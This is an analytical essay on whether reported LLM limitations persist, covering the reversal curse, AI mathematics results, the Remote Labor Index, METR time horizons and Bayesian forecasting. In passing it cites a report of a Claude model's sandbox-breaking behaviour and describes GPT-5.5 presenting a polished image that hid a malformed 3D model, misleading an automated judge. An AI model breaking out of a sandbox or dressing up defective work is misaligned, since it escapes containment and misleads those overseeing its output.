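A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer the question "Who was the first woman in space?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that LLMs often can't do this. They invented celebrities, so that no model could already know the facts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further on a small set of examples) on sentences that gave each fact in one order.

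The largest GPT-3 model could name the right person from a description 96.7% of the time when the training sentences put the description before the name, but never when they put the name first. In that case, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Larger models, different settings, more data, paraphrases and adding other facts in both orders made no difference.

GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. Berglund and colleagues called this result tentative because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data. They also found that a model can easily reverse a fact in the prompt, so the weakness was in what models learn from training text and didn't show that they fail to understand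 the logic.

Other researchers had a partial explanation within two months. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, got about 80% on a reversal task where Llama got 0%. A modified training method then raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues had models read each text forward and backward, with names kept intact, which also helped greatly. They argued that more ordinary text wouldn't solve the problem, because most facts appear rarely and many will appear in only one order even in trillions of words.

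*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used artificial facts to separate word order from meaning, and concluded that word order caused the reversal failure. When a model had seen facts in both orders, it was about equally accurate in both directions.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, then compared three ways of training. The usual method trains the model to predict the next word from the words before it. Masked training hides words anywhere in a sentence, and the model predicts them using the text on both sides. A mixed method shows the model a passage with some words hidden, followed by the complete passage, which the model predicts one word at a time.

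| Reversal test | Next-word training | Masked training | Mixed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial facts | Near 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Nonsense words | Near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Fictional celebrities | Near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% |

The improvement disappeared if the training never required the model to predict the first item in a fact from the second. Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity for a fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a simple statistical test couldn't reliably tell such a pair from certain pairs of different facts. The model seemed to have stored each fact twice without learning a general way to reverse facts, though the test could have missed a more complicated link.

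How long the reversal curse lasted therefore depends on the claim. In the 2026 experiments, next-word training on a fact in one order still didn't teach the other order, although the largest model tested had only 4 billion parameters. The broader claim that language models can't answer reversed questions was wrong by November 2023. A chatbot that looks a fact up also avoids the problem, because the fact is then in its prompt. Targeted training raised the score, but the models still couldn't generalize from one order to the other.

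### Research mathematics in 2026

Alberto (2026) judges in *The Month AI Conquered Math* that AI was better at mathematics than students but worse than professors at the end of 2025. In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt said on the Epoch AI podcast episode *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that models were at "about the level of a contest problem", though he thought users could probably get more out of them with some work. Alberto writes that Litt's assessment was obsolete by May.

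Signs of this appeared as early as February, when the organizers of a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have AI models solve ten research-level questions. Mathematicians had chosen the questions because they were unlikely to be in training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. By August OpenAI had solved ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade, for under $2,000 each. In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing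 maths problems* (2026).

The same model wrote the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems addressed in them, of which the model fully solved 63% and proved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model wasn't mainly searching for exceptions to other people's conjectures. An average result took about three hours of the computation available to paying ChatGPT users. Leech and colleagues very roughly price that at $100 to $1,000, so enormous spending on each problem can't explain most of the results.

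One manuscript took a large step toward the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a function that determines how the prime numbers are spread out. Under the hypothesis, every nontrivial zero of this function has a real part of exactly 1/2. The manuscript proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, where earlier work had excluded only a thin, narrowing slice. OpenAI didn't obtain this result with its standard procedure, so it probably took much more than three hours of computation. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis with internal Claude models. They also wrote the proof in Lean, and the Lean community verified it.

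In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi points out that it is much harder here than after earlier successes to argue that companies pick out famous problems that happen to be easy for AI, because people had long named this problem as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. This wasn't a test of AI working alone, since Alpöge chose the general approach and guided the work to the right setting, though by his account Claude far outpaced him near the end.

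*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) begins with the fact that, a few years earlier, people were mocking models for failing to multiply consistently. In the few months before the post appeared in December 2026, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems. Someone who concluded from the multiplication errors of 2023 that LLMs would never do serious mathematics was badly wrong, although it was right to conclude that GPT-4 couldn't be trusted with unaided arithmetic.

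Outsiders still can't calculate a failure rate from the successes. Willison (2026) noted in August that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. Hindustan Times reports that the company also released no data on which problems the model failed to solve in October, so outsiders can't test a later model on them.

### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, whose results are often harder to check than mathematical proofs. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

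When the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the index in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%. Its developers described performance as near the floor, in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index*. In November 2026 Anthropic gave a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model. The rates imply these numbers of projects:

| AI system | Automation rate | Projects, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
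| Best agent at the index's release | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) reported that the rate had "barely moved" by mid-2026 and was still under 5%. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Fable 5 at 15.8% less than eight months after the index came out. Someone who read only the trade article would have underestimated how quickly the limit was changing.

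Better models account for only part of the rise to 15.8%, because the testers also improved the setup. They ran GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in the companies' own coding tools, let them operate more than 30 professional programs, and allowed up to 24 hours per project. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer approved it or the budget ran out. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had the same kind of setup, so comparing them best isolates the effect of the model. Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, but it also had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, mainly because it costs more per token.

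They also tried replacing the human judges with an AI system that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept the work. They adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models, but it accepted far too many projects from newer ones, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when people accepted 6.25%. In one case GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make a good-looking picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file. Anyone who relied on the automated judge would have thought the limit was falling two or three times as fast as it was.

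The best agent, at 41.3%, still fell short on about 141 of the 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as projects took people longer. In its mid-2026 results, models still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game, but they finished some coding work in minutes that would take a person hours. The remaining failures depend less on the length of a project than on the kind of work and on whether the agent can operate the software and notice defects in its own output.

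### Limits that have shrunk without disappearing

Hallucination has lasted longer than most of the limits on contest problems. In 2026, models from four companies still sometimes failed to use knowledge they had shown on a separate question. Newer models also still invented software packages, though their rates fell within a narrower range than in 2024. Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in reliability over two years of releases.

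People judge these limits by a different standard from the ones that were overcome quickly. One gold-medal performance refutes the claim that AI can't win gold at the Olympiad. Since everyone agrees that models are often right, a correct answer doesn't refute the claim that they hallucinate, and the error rate has to become low enough for a particular use. So a list of things AI "still can't do" will tend to fill up with reliability problems as one-time feats are achieved and removed. That pattern partly reflects what AI is actually bad at and partly results from the difference in standards.

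### Marcus's lists and Collins's prediction

Gary Marcus has published lists of failures and predictions for years, so his record is easier to check than that of critics who make no specific claims. In 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis listed mistakes by GPT-3. In one example, a lawyer finds his suit stained before a court appearance, and GPT-3 has him wear a bathing suit instead. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2022 that such lists were a poor guide to the limits of future models because larger models kept getting the old examples right. Marcus replied that a model could get published examples right and still have the underlying weakness.

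Both sides had a point. Published examples can get into training data, so a later success on the same sentence is weak evidence, and GPT-3's success on only some of its multiplication problems shows that learning can be narrow. But if models can succeed on every example without that counting against the claim, the examples weren't much evidence for it either. New questions of the same kind, written after the new model's training, would be a fair test for both sides.

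Marcus's later lists are better because they have deadlines. In 2022 he named five things he expected AI to be unable to do by 2029, including working as a competent cook in any kitchen and turning any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. In 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, who wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The proof task is on both lists, and AI has come close to it, since the Riemann hypothesis and many of OpenAI's results came with proofs in Lean. But AI had helped to find most of those proofs, and Marcus specified arbitrary proofs from the literature. Tasks such as writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize will be harder to settle, because the two sides could disagree about the judging.

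In 2026, shortly after the Navier–Stokes result, the sociologist of science Harry Collins made a new claim of this kind in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. He grants that computers can make discoveries in what he calls a closed space, where people have already agreed on the data or the rules. He includes chess, mathematics, protein folding and much of molecular biology in this category. He cites BACON, a 1980s program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted those laws, whereas Kepler had to decide which observations to trust and what counted as a result.

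Collins thinks this second kind of work depends on belonging to a community. He believes human intelligence is found more in groups than in individual brains, much as the English language belongs to its speakers collectively and no one person controls how it changes. People become members by taking part in a group's language and activities. LLMs imitate the language very well by analyzing text, but they don't take part when scientists invent new terms for unforeseen problems.

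Some AI results in physics help show what his claim excludes. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems about black holes. One involved a calculation for very small model universes that physicists had found too laborious to finish in 2003. The AI completed it largely on its own and found that black holes form abruptly in those universes, as they do in large ones. This was a real discovery, but physicists had already set up the question and agreed on the theory, so Collins can consistently say it was made in a closed space.

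Collins drew this line in the same article as the prediction, so it isn't an excuse made after the fact. But people may later call any field closed once AI succeeds in it. A fair test would be to name in advance a field where scientists still disagree about what to measure, then see whether they adopt a concept or type of measurement that an AI system proposed. The reason Collins gives could also stop applying. AI agents already exchange messages with researchers and run experiments. If they come to take part in a scientific community over months, his account doesn't clearly rule out their learning what its members learn. He answers "Not yet" to whether machines can fully imitate human intelligence, which is more cautious than his title.

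### Why nobody can compute a survival rate yet

The cases above can't show what share of reported limits last for one year, or for three, because they are the famous ones. Writers tend to remember cases that support their argument, such as the Olympiad for rapid progress or hallucination for criticism. Developers also give famous tests more attention and may train models on them. An obscure failure may never be retested, and someone counting from the literature would then record it as a lasting limit even though nobody had checked.

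Recent limits have also had little time to fall. Suppose that researchers report 100 limits at the start of each of three years, and that every limit still standing has a 30% chance of falling in any given year. At the end of the third year, the oldest group has faced that chance three times, the next group twice and the newest once. The number that have fallen is

$$100(1-0.7^3)+100(1-0.7^2)+100(1-0.7)\approx 66+51+30=147$$

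About 51% of the 300 limits are still standing. Now suppose that the number of reports grows, with 100 in the first year, 300 in the second and 900 in the third. The number that have fallen is then about

$$66+153+270=489$$

out of 1,300, so 62% are still standing. Limits fall at exactly the same speed in both cases. They merely look more durable in the second case because more of them are new. Papers on LLM limitations have multiplied in recent years, so this would distort any simple count.

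Researchers who study how long patients survive have a standard way around this problem. For each year after a limit's first report, they would divide the number that fell during that year by the number still standing at its start:

$$h_t=\frac{\text{limits that fell in year } t}{\text{limits still standing at the start of year } t}$$

Both examples then correctly give 30% for every year. A recently reported limit counts only for the time since it was reported. The method still needs the date each limit stopped holding, but a limit is given a date only when somebody retests it. A weakness that disappeared in January but wasn't retested until December would seem to have lasted almost a year longer than it did.

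Deciding when a reported limit has been overcome may be the hardest part of measuring how long limits last, because different criteria would give different survival rates from the same results. On PlanBench, o1-preview solved nearly all the ordinary block problems but only about half of the disguised ones. Training on the right kind of example gave perfect scores on a simple reversal test, but the model still seemed to store each fact twice. The limit reported in the Remote Labor Index could count as overturned because 41.3% is far above the floor, or as standing because the best agent still fails at most of the work.

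A better estimate would start with a random sample of limitation papers from each year. Researchers could draw it from the 14,648 that Kostikova and colleagues identified, after removing those that don't report a model failing at a task. They would decide in advance what score counts as overcoming each limit, then run a current model on the original test and on new questions that probe the same weakness, first with the original tools and then with better ones. Comparing the scores would show how often models had overcome a limit and how often they had only learned the original test.

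## How much a limitation finding should change a forecast

Nobody yet knows what share of reported limitations last, so a forecaster who reads about a new one has to start from a rough guess and adjust it. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the adjustment for failures and breakthroughs alike, and a single paper about either usually justifies only a small change.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Call a limit lasting if no publicly available model will overcome it in the next five years, and temporary if one will. The odds that a limit is lasting equal the probability that it is lasting divided by the probability that it is temporary. A probability of 20% therefore means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. After a new piece of evidence, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio:

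$$\underbrace{\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}}_{\text{posterior odds}}=\underbrace{\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}}_{\text{prior odds}}\times\underbrace{\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

Here $H$ is the hypothesis that the limit will last, and $E$ is the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of $E$ if $H$ is true divided by its probability if $H$ is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of $H$ unchanged.

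An accurate, careful paper about a model's failure can have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Researchers write papers about tasks that models will manage next year as well as tasks that models will keep failing for decades. Thousands of limitation papers come out every year, and some tests contain only questions that a model got wrong. A paper on a given failure may well appear whether or not the limit lasts, in which case it is weak evidence about how long the limit will last.

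### A failure paper, then a retest

The probabilities in this example are illustrative. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that some limit is lasting. A failure paper would appear with probability 0.9 if the limit is lasting and 0.6 if it is temporary, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5. After the paper appears, the odds and the probability are

$$0.25\times\frac{0.9}{0.6}=0.375,\qquad \frac{0.375}{1+0.375}\approx 27\%$$

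Then a new generation of models comes out, and testers repeat the experiment with good tools and strong elicitation. The models would still fail with probability 0.95 if the limit is lasting. That figure is below 1 because leaked questions or lenient grading could produce a false pass. If the limit is temporary, they would still fail with probability 0.3. When they do fail, the forecaster gets

$$0.375\times\frac{0.95}{0.3}\approx 1.19,\qquad \frac{1.19}{1+1.19}\approx 54\%$$

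If the new models had passed, the ratio would have been 0.05/0.7, and the probability would have dropped from 27% to under 3%. The retest was more informative than the original paper because either result was plausible.

Readers who agree on everything in the paper can still disagree about what it implies, and most of that disagreement will be about how often a temporary limit would produce the same evidence. Someone who thinks a temporary limit would lead to such a paper only 30% of the time gets a likelihood ratio of 3 and a probability of 43% from the paper alone. Someone who thinks it would do so 90% of the time stays at 20%.

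Additional papers add less evidence when their tests overlap. Five independent papers, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the probability from 20% to about 65%. But if all five tested the same few models on similar questions, the later papers mostly repeat the first, and multiplying the ratios counts one failure five times.

### The same arithmetic for a capability gain

In another illustrative example, a forecaster gives a 30% probability that a company's new agent can do most of the accounting at an ordinary firm. The company then announces that the agent did well on a benchmark of accounting tasks. The probability of such an announcement is 0.95 if the agent can do the work, and still 0.5 if it can't, because the company chose the benchmark, the setup and the scores it published. The likelihood ratio is 1.9, which raises the forecast to 45%. An outside team then tries the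 agent on a random sample of real accounting jobs and publishes every result. If good results have probability 0.8 when the agent can do the work and 0.1 when it can't, the ratio is 8, and good results raise the forecast from 45% to 87%.

A success can be close to conclusive for a narrow claim. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026 would have been almost impossible if AI could not contribute to major mathematical discoveries, so it has an enormous likelihood ratio for the claim that AI can. Its ratio for the claim about accounting is much nearer to 1. A single failure rarely has such a high ratio for any claim about future models, since it shows only that one model failed in one setup.

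How much a finding should change a forecast also depends on how likely the forecaster thought the finding was. The probability of a hypothesis $H$ after seeing evidence $E$ is $P(H)\,P(E\mid H)/P(E)$, which can't exceed $P(H)/P(E)$. If a forecaster expected a finding with 90% probability, seeing it can raise a hypothesis from 20% to at most $0.2/0.9\approx 22\%$.

The same report should change different readers' forecasts by different amounts, depending on what they already expected. The blogger thezvi makes this point in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, about a study of Anthropic that METR published in November 2026. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) METR concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's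 own research work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, so thezvi made only minor updates. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so the finding should have moved him much further. thezvi adds that anyone who made a major update must have made a mistake before. That is too strong, because one in ten of the things a well-calibrated forecaster considers 10% likely will still happen.

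Outsiders can't fully weigh this evidence themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

One finding can also have different ratios for different forecasts. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the study as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate until AI reaches superintelligence. The second forecast needs a feedback loop in which better models do more research, this work raises total research effort, and that effort produces still better models. A doubling of pace is good evidence that better models supply more research labor. It also rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments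 would prevent any large speedup. But the shortage could still slow progress later, so Davidson changed his mind less about that part of the loop.

### When a limit is strong evidence

A finding is strong evidence of a lasting limit when a temporary limit would rarely produce it. The best evidence of this kind is a theorem whose assumptions fit the systems people will use, because it shows that no future model of the type it describes can succeed. If the assumptions don't fit, the theorem hardly changes the odds that the limit will last.

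A flat trend across several generations of models is better evidence of a lasting limitation than one bad score. If a score stays at 2% while models improve at everything else, the limitation is less likely to be temporary with each new generation. The trend has to be long enough, though. Larger models did worse on 11 tasks in the Inverse Scaling Prize, but scores on six of them later rose.

A limitation should change a forecast more if it has persisted despite sustained efforts to fix it than if nobody has worked on it. Companies have strong commercial reasons to reduce hallucination, yet it has persisted through years of well-funded work. Models may fail at an obscure puzzle only because no developer has tried to train them on it.

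A limit can be certain to last and still have little effect on a forecast. Let $L$ mean that the limit is lasting and $F$ that the forecast event happens. Then

$$P(F)=P(F\mid L)\,P(L)+P(F\mid \text{not }L)\,P(\text{not }L)$$

Suppose $F$ is that AI agents will do most small firms' bookkeeping by 2030, and its probability is 60% if the limit is temporary. If the limit is in unaided multiplication, an agent can use a calculator, so the probability might still be 58% even if the limit is lasting. Raising $P(L)$ from 20% to 54%, as in the example above, then lowers the forecast only from 60% to 59%. Now suppose the limit is that models invent figures in a few of every hundred entries. The probability might be only 10% if this limit is lasting, and the same evidence would then lower the forecast from 50% to 33%.

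Lawrence Chan, who reran part of Apple's puzzle experiment, proposed three standards for a good critique of LLMs. First, it should rest on a strong empirical trend or an applicable theoretical result instead of a few toy examples. Second, it should address the main reasons for optimism about LLMs and explain why the limitation will matter anyway. Those reasons include their fluency, coding, broad knowledge and growing skill as software agents. Third, it should argue that the limitation will persist despite further progress and researchers' best efforts to overcome it.

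A limitation finding has a higher likelihood ratio, and so should change a forecast more, when it includes a solid trend and a reason to expect the limitation to persist. A response to the optimists' arguments shows that the limitation is relevant to their forecasts. Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" did poorly by these standards because it relied on four toy puzzles and gave the models no tools.

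Chan said he would expect LLMs to reach a dead end if developers became unable to train models with more computation, if models stayed easily distracted by irrelevant details, or if reliability stopped improving far below human levels. Reliability currently gives the most reason for concern because Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains, though those gains don't show that it has stopped improving.

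He asks for a reason to expect a limitation to persist, which is fair only if optimists also have to explain why capabilities will keep improving.

### How well people have forecast AI

In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd gave such an explanation. He argued that pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation while a model answers, and better software for agents would all keep producing progress through 2028. He also gave numbers, and joined a forecasting panel that August. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened by October 2026.

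| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
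| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None by now (most forecasters) | None |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that a reader would have done well to assume that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

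The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. It happened in 2026. Todd had put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who expected something like it. According to Todd, Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

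Todd chose which forecasts to score, and the result supports his view that AI is moving quickly. But most of the outcomes are numbers anyone can check, and he reports that one of his forecasts, $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, may be too high.

Other records are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in one survey was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, at 40% against an actual 40.7%, and about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. The survey underestimated scores on a computer-use test by about 13 percentage points and on a cybersecurity test by 20. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared 352 AI scientists' predictions about 32 milestones with events six years later, and judged the predictions "just right" overall. Forecasters have therefore underestimated AI mostly in the past 18 months.

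AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict Todd. By August it had graded five well-known predictions, four of which failed because they were too optimistic, including Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the ledger collects the most publicized predictions, which are likely to be extreme, and it counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss. The one correct prediction was of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where graders can mark solutions with confidence.

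Forecasters have also been overconfident in both directions. Carlini asked readers of his website for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the answers to questions about AI in 2027. On a question about programming contests, many gave ranges so narrow that at most half of those ranges could be right, whatever happened. This is a reason to keep the prior away from 0% and 100% when applying Bayes' theorem. A forecaster who starts at 1% needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach even odds.

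### What METR's time horizons can forecast

METR's time horizons are probably the most influential trend in AI forecasting, and their recent growth is a large part of the case against pessimism. In its original data, METR (2026) found that the best model's horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026, and public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, the horizon grows about 10 times longer in a year, compared with about 3.3 times at the earlier rate.

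Time-horizon estimates for individual models are very uncertain. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. Part of the problem was that, in the task set it introduced in January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

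The growth rate is more solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error by a factor of 2.3 moves the date at which models reach a given length by only

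$$3.6\times\log_2 2.3\approx 4.3\text{ months}$$

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, their faster times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, which might affect the doubling time.

A bigger uncertainty for most forecasts is whether the trend applies to other kinds of work. Nearly all the tasks involve software, and Lee notes that they are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work: a program scores the results, no other agents are involved, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. A horizon of 27 hours therefore doesn't mean a model can do anything a person can do in 27 hours. Marcus doubts, for example, that a model with a 16-hour horizon could watch a new two-hour film and discuss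 its plot sensibly.

METR included some open-ended work in its November tests. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments and failed to design useful evaluations. Kinniment and colleagues nonetheless found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

Records of real work show lower success rates but fast improvement. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at an estimated 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 13% in March. That was also higher than their 23% success rate in March on tasks half as long. But success depended heavily on the job. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

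Naam argues that benchmarks select for clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to grade them. He is right that this makes METR's chart a poor forecast of when agents will handle a whole job. But his argument about slow growth uses an 80% success rate, and the OpenAI figures show considerable growth at lower rates. Forecasts should give more weight to the lower rates for work that people review, and to the 80% figures or stricter ones for unsupervised work.

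### Open-ended work and slow organizations

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a more careful case for caution than the claim that AI has stopped improving. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but they think the speed at which people and organizations change will determine how quickly it affects society. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

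Much of their evidence for the chasm comes from an experiment they helped to run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing credits and web access, but it couldn't look up the answers because they weren't online. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers as if they were conference submissions.

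The agent did all the engineering without help, but both papers got clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It proposed research directions much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. It abandoned its most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the human graders later found, but the agent responded mainly by adding caveats. GPT-5.6 Sol, run in OpenAI's own coding tool on one of the two questions, made nearly all the same mistakes.

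By Chan's standards, this is a much better critique than Apple's. It tests the ability that forecasts of explosive AI progress depend on, and the second model makes it less likely that the software around the agent caused the failure. The weakness may plausibly persist, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was good. However, the study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. It also has no earlier results to compare with, so it can't show a trend, and a temporary limit would probably have produced the same two rejections in mid-2026.

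Agents can already do some open-ended tasks. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It needed one intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. Unlike research, though, publishing an app has a definite end point. The Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, provides stronger counterevidence. Its best score rose from 15.8% to 41.3% during 2026. Performance on open-ended tasks is therefore improving, although the gap between them and verifiable tasks could still be growing if performance on verifiable tasks is rising faster.

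The argument about organizations, unlike the one about open-ended tasks, implies that findings about what AI can do should change some forecasts little. In Kapoor and colleagues' example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. A forecast of how many new drugs will reach patients by 2028 should therefore change little whether a paper shows AI failing to find drug candidates or finding many. In the formula for $P(F)$, the two conditional probabilities are nearly equal. Evidence that regulators were accepting faster kinds of trial would matter more than either paper. Kapoor and colleagues want people to work on such obstacles, and criticize both those who ignore them and those who treat them as permanent.

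Todd's comparison gives this view some support. Capabilities rose much faster than most people expected, but large effects on GDP and employment have not appeared, and few forecasters expected them by now. However, revenue and the share of work done with AI's help also beat the forecasts, so organizations have adopted AI faster than most people predicted.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, compared AI with electricity and the internet, which were transformative but remained under human control. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance from recursive self-improvement. METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic makes that exception more pressing than it was when he spoke in July. He also argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. That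 seems right for jobs that depend on institutions and physical processes, but less certain for work that a company can quickly hand over to software.

### Whether past pessimism justifies discounting new limits

The record justifies a lower prior in some areas where forecasters have recently expected too little of models, but it doesn't justify dismissing every new limitation finding. Scores on mathematics and coding benchmarks with checkable answers have repeatedly beaten expectations, so a forecaster might give a new limit of that type a prior of 10% instead of 20%. After the failure paper and the retest from the worked example, the probability would be 35% instead of 54%. The forecaster shouldn't also reduce the likelihood ratios merely because pessimists were wrong before, since the lower prior already accounts for that.

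The overturned limits are also less independent than they look in a list, because reinforcement learning on checkable problems probably helped models past many of them at about the same time. Twenty successes with a shared cause are weaker evidence that models will overcome the next limit than twenty with separate causes, particularly if reinforcement learning works badly on the kind of problem involved. For the same reason, a slowdown in one of Todd's four sources of progress could make many optimistic forecasts fail together.

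It also isn't clear that limitation papers caused the errors. Todd blames his slow forecasts mainly on doubt about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue. He also misread low scores. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a score of 4% may be a sign of rapid progress. He mentions expecting a particular limit only in mathematics, a gap between hard problems with known answers and new insights. That gap resembles the one Kapoor and colleagues now describe between verifiable and open-ended tasks. The mathematics gap closed quickly, which is a reason to take their version less seriously. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a computer can check a new proof but not a new research agenda.

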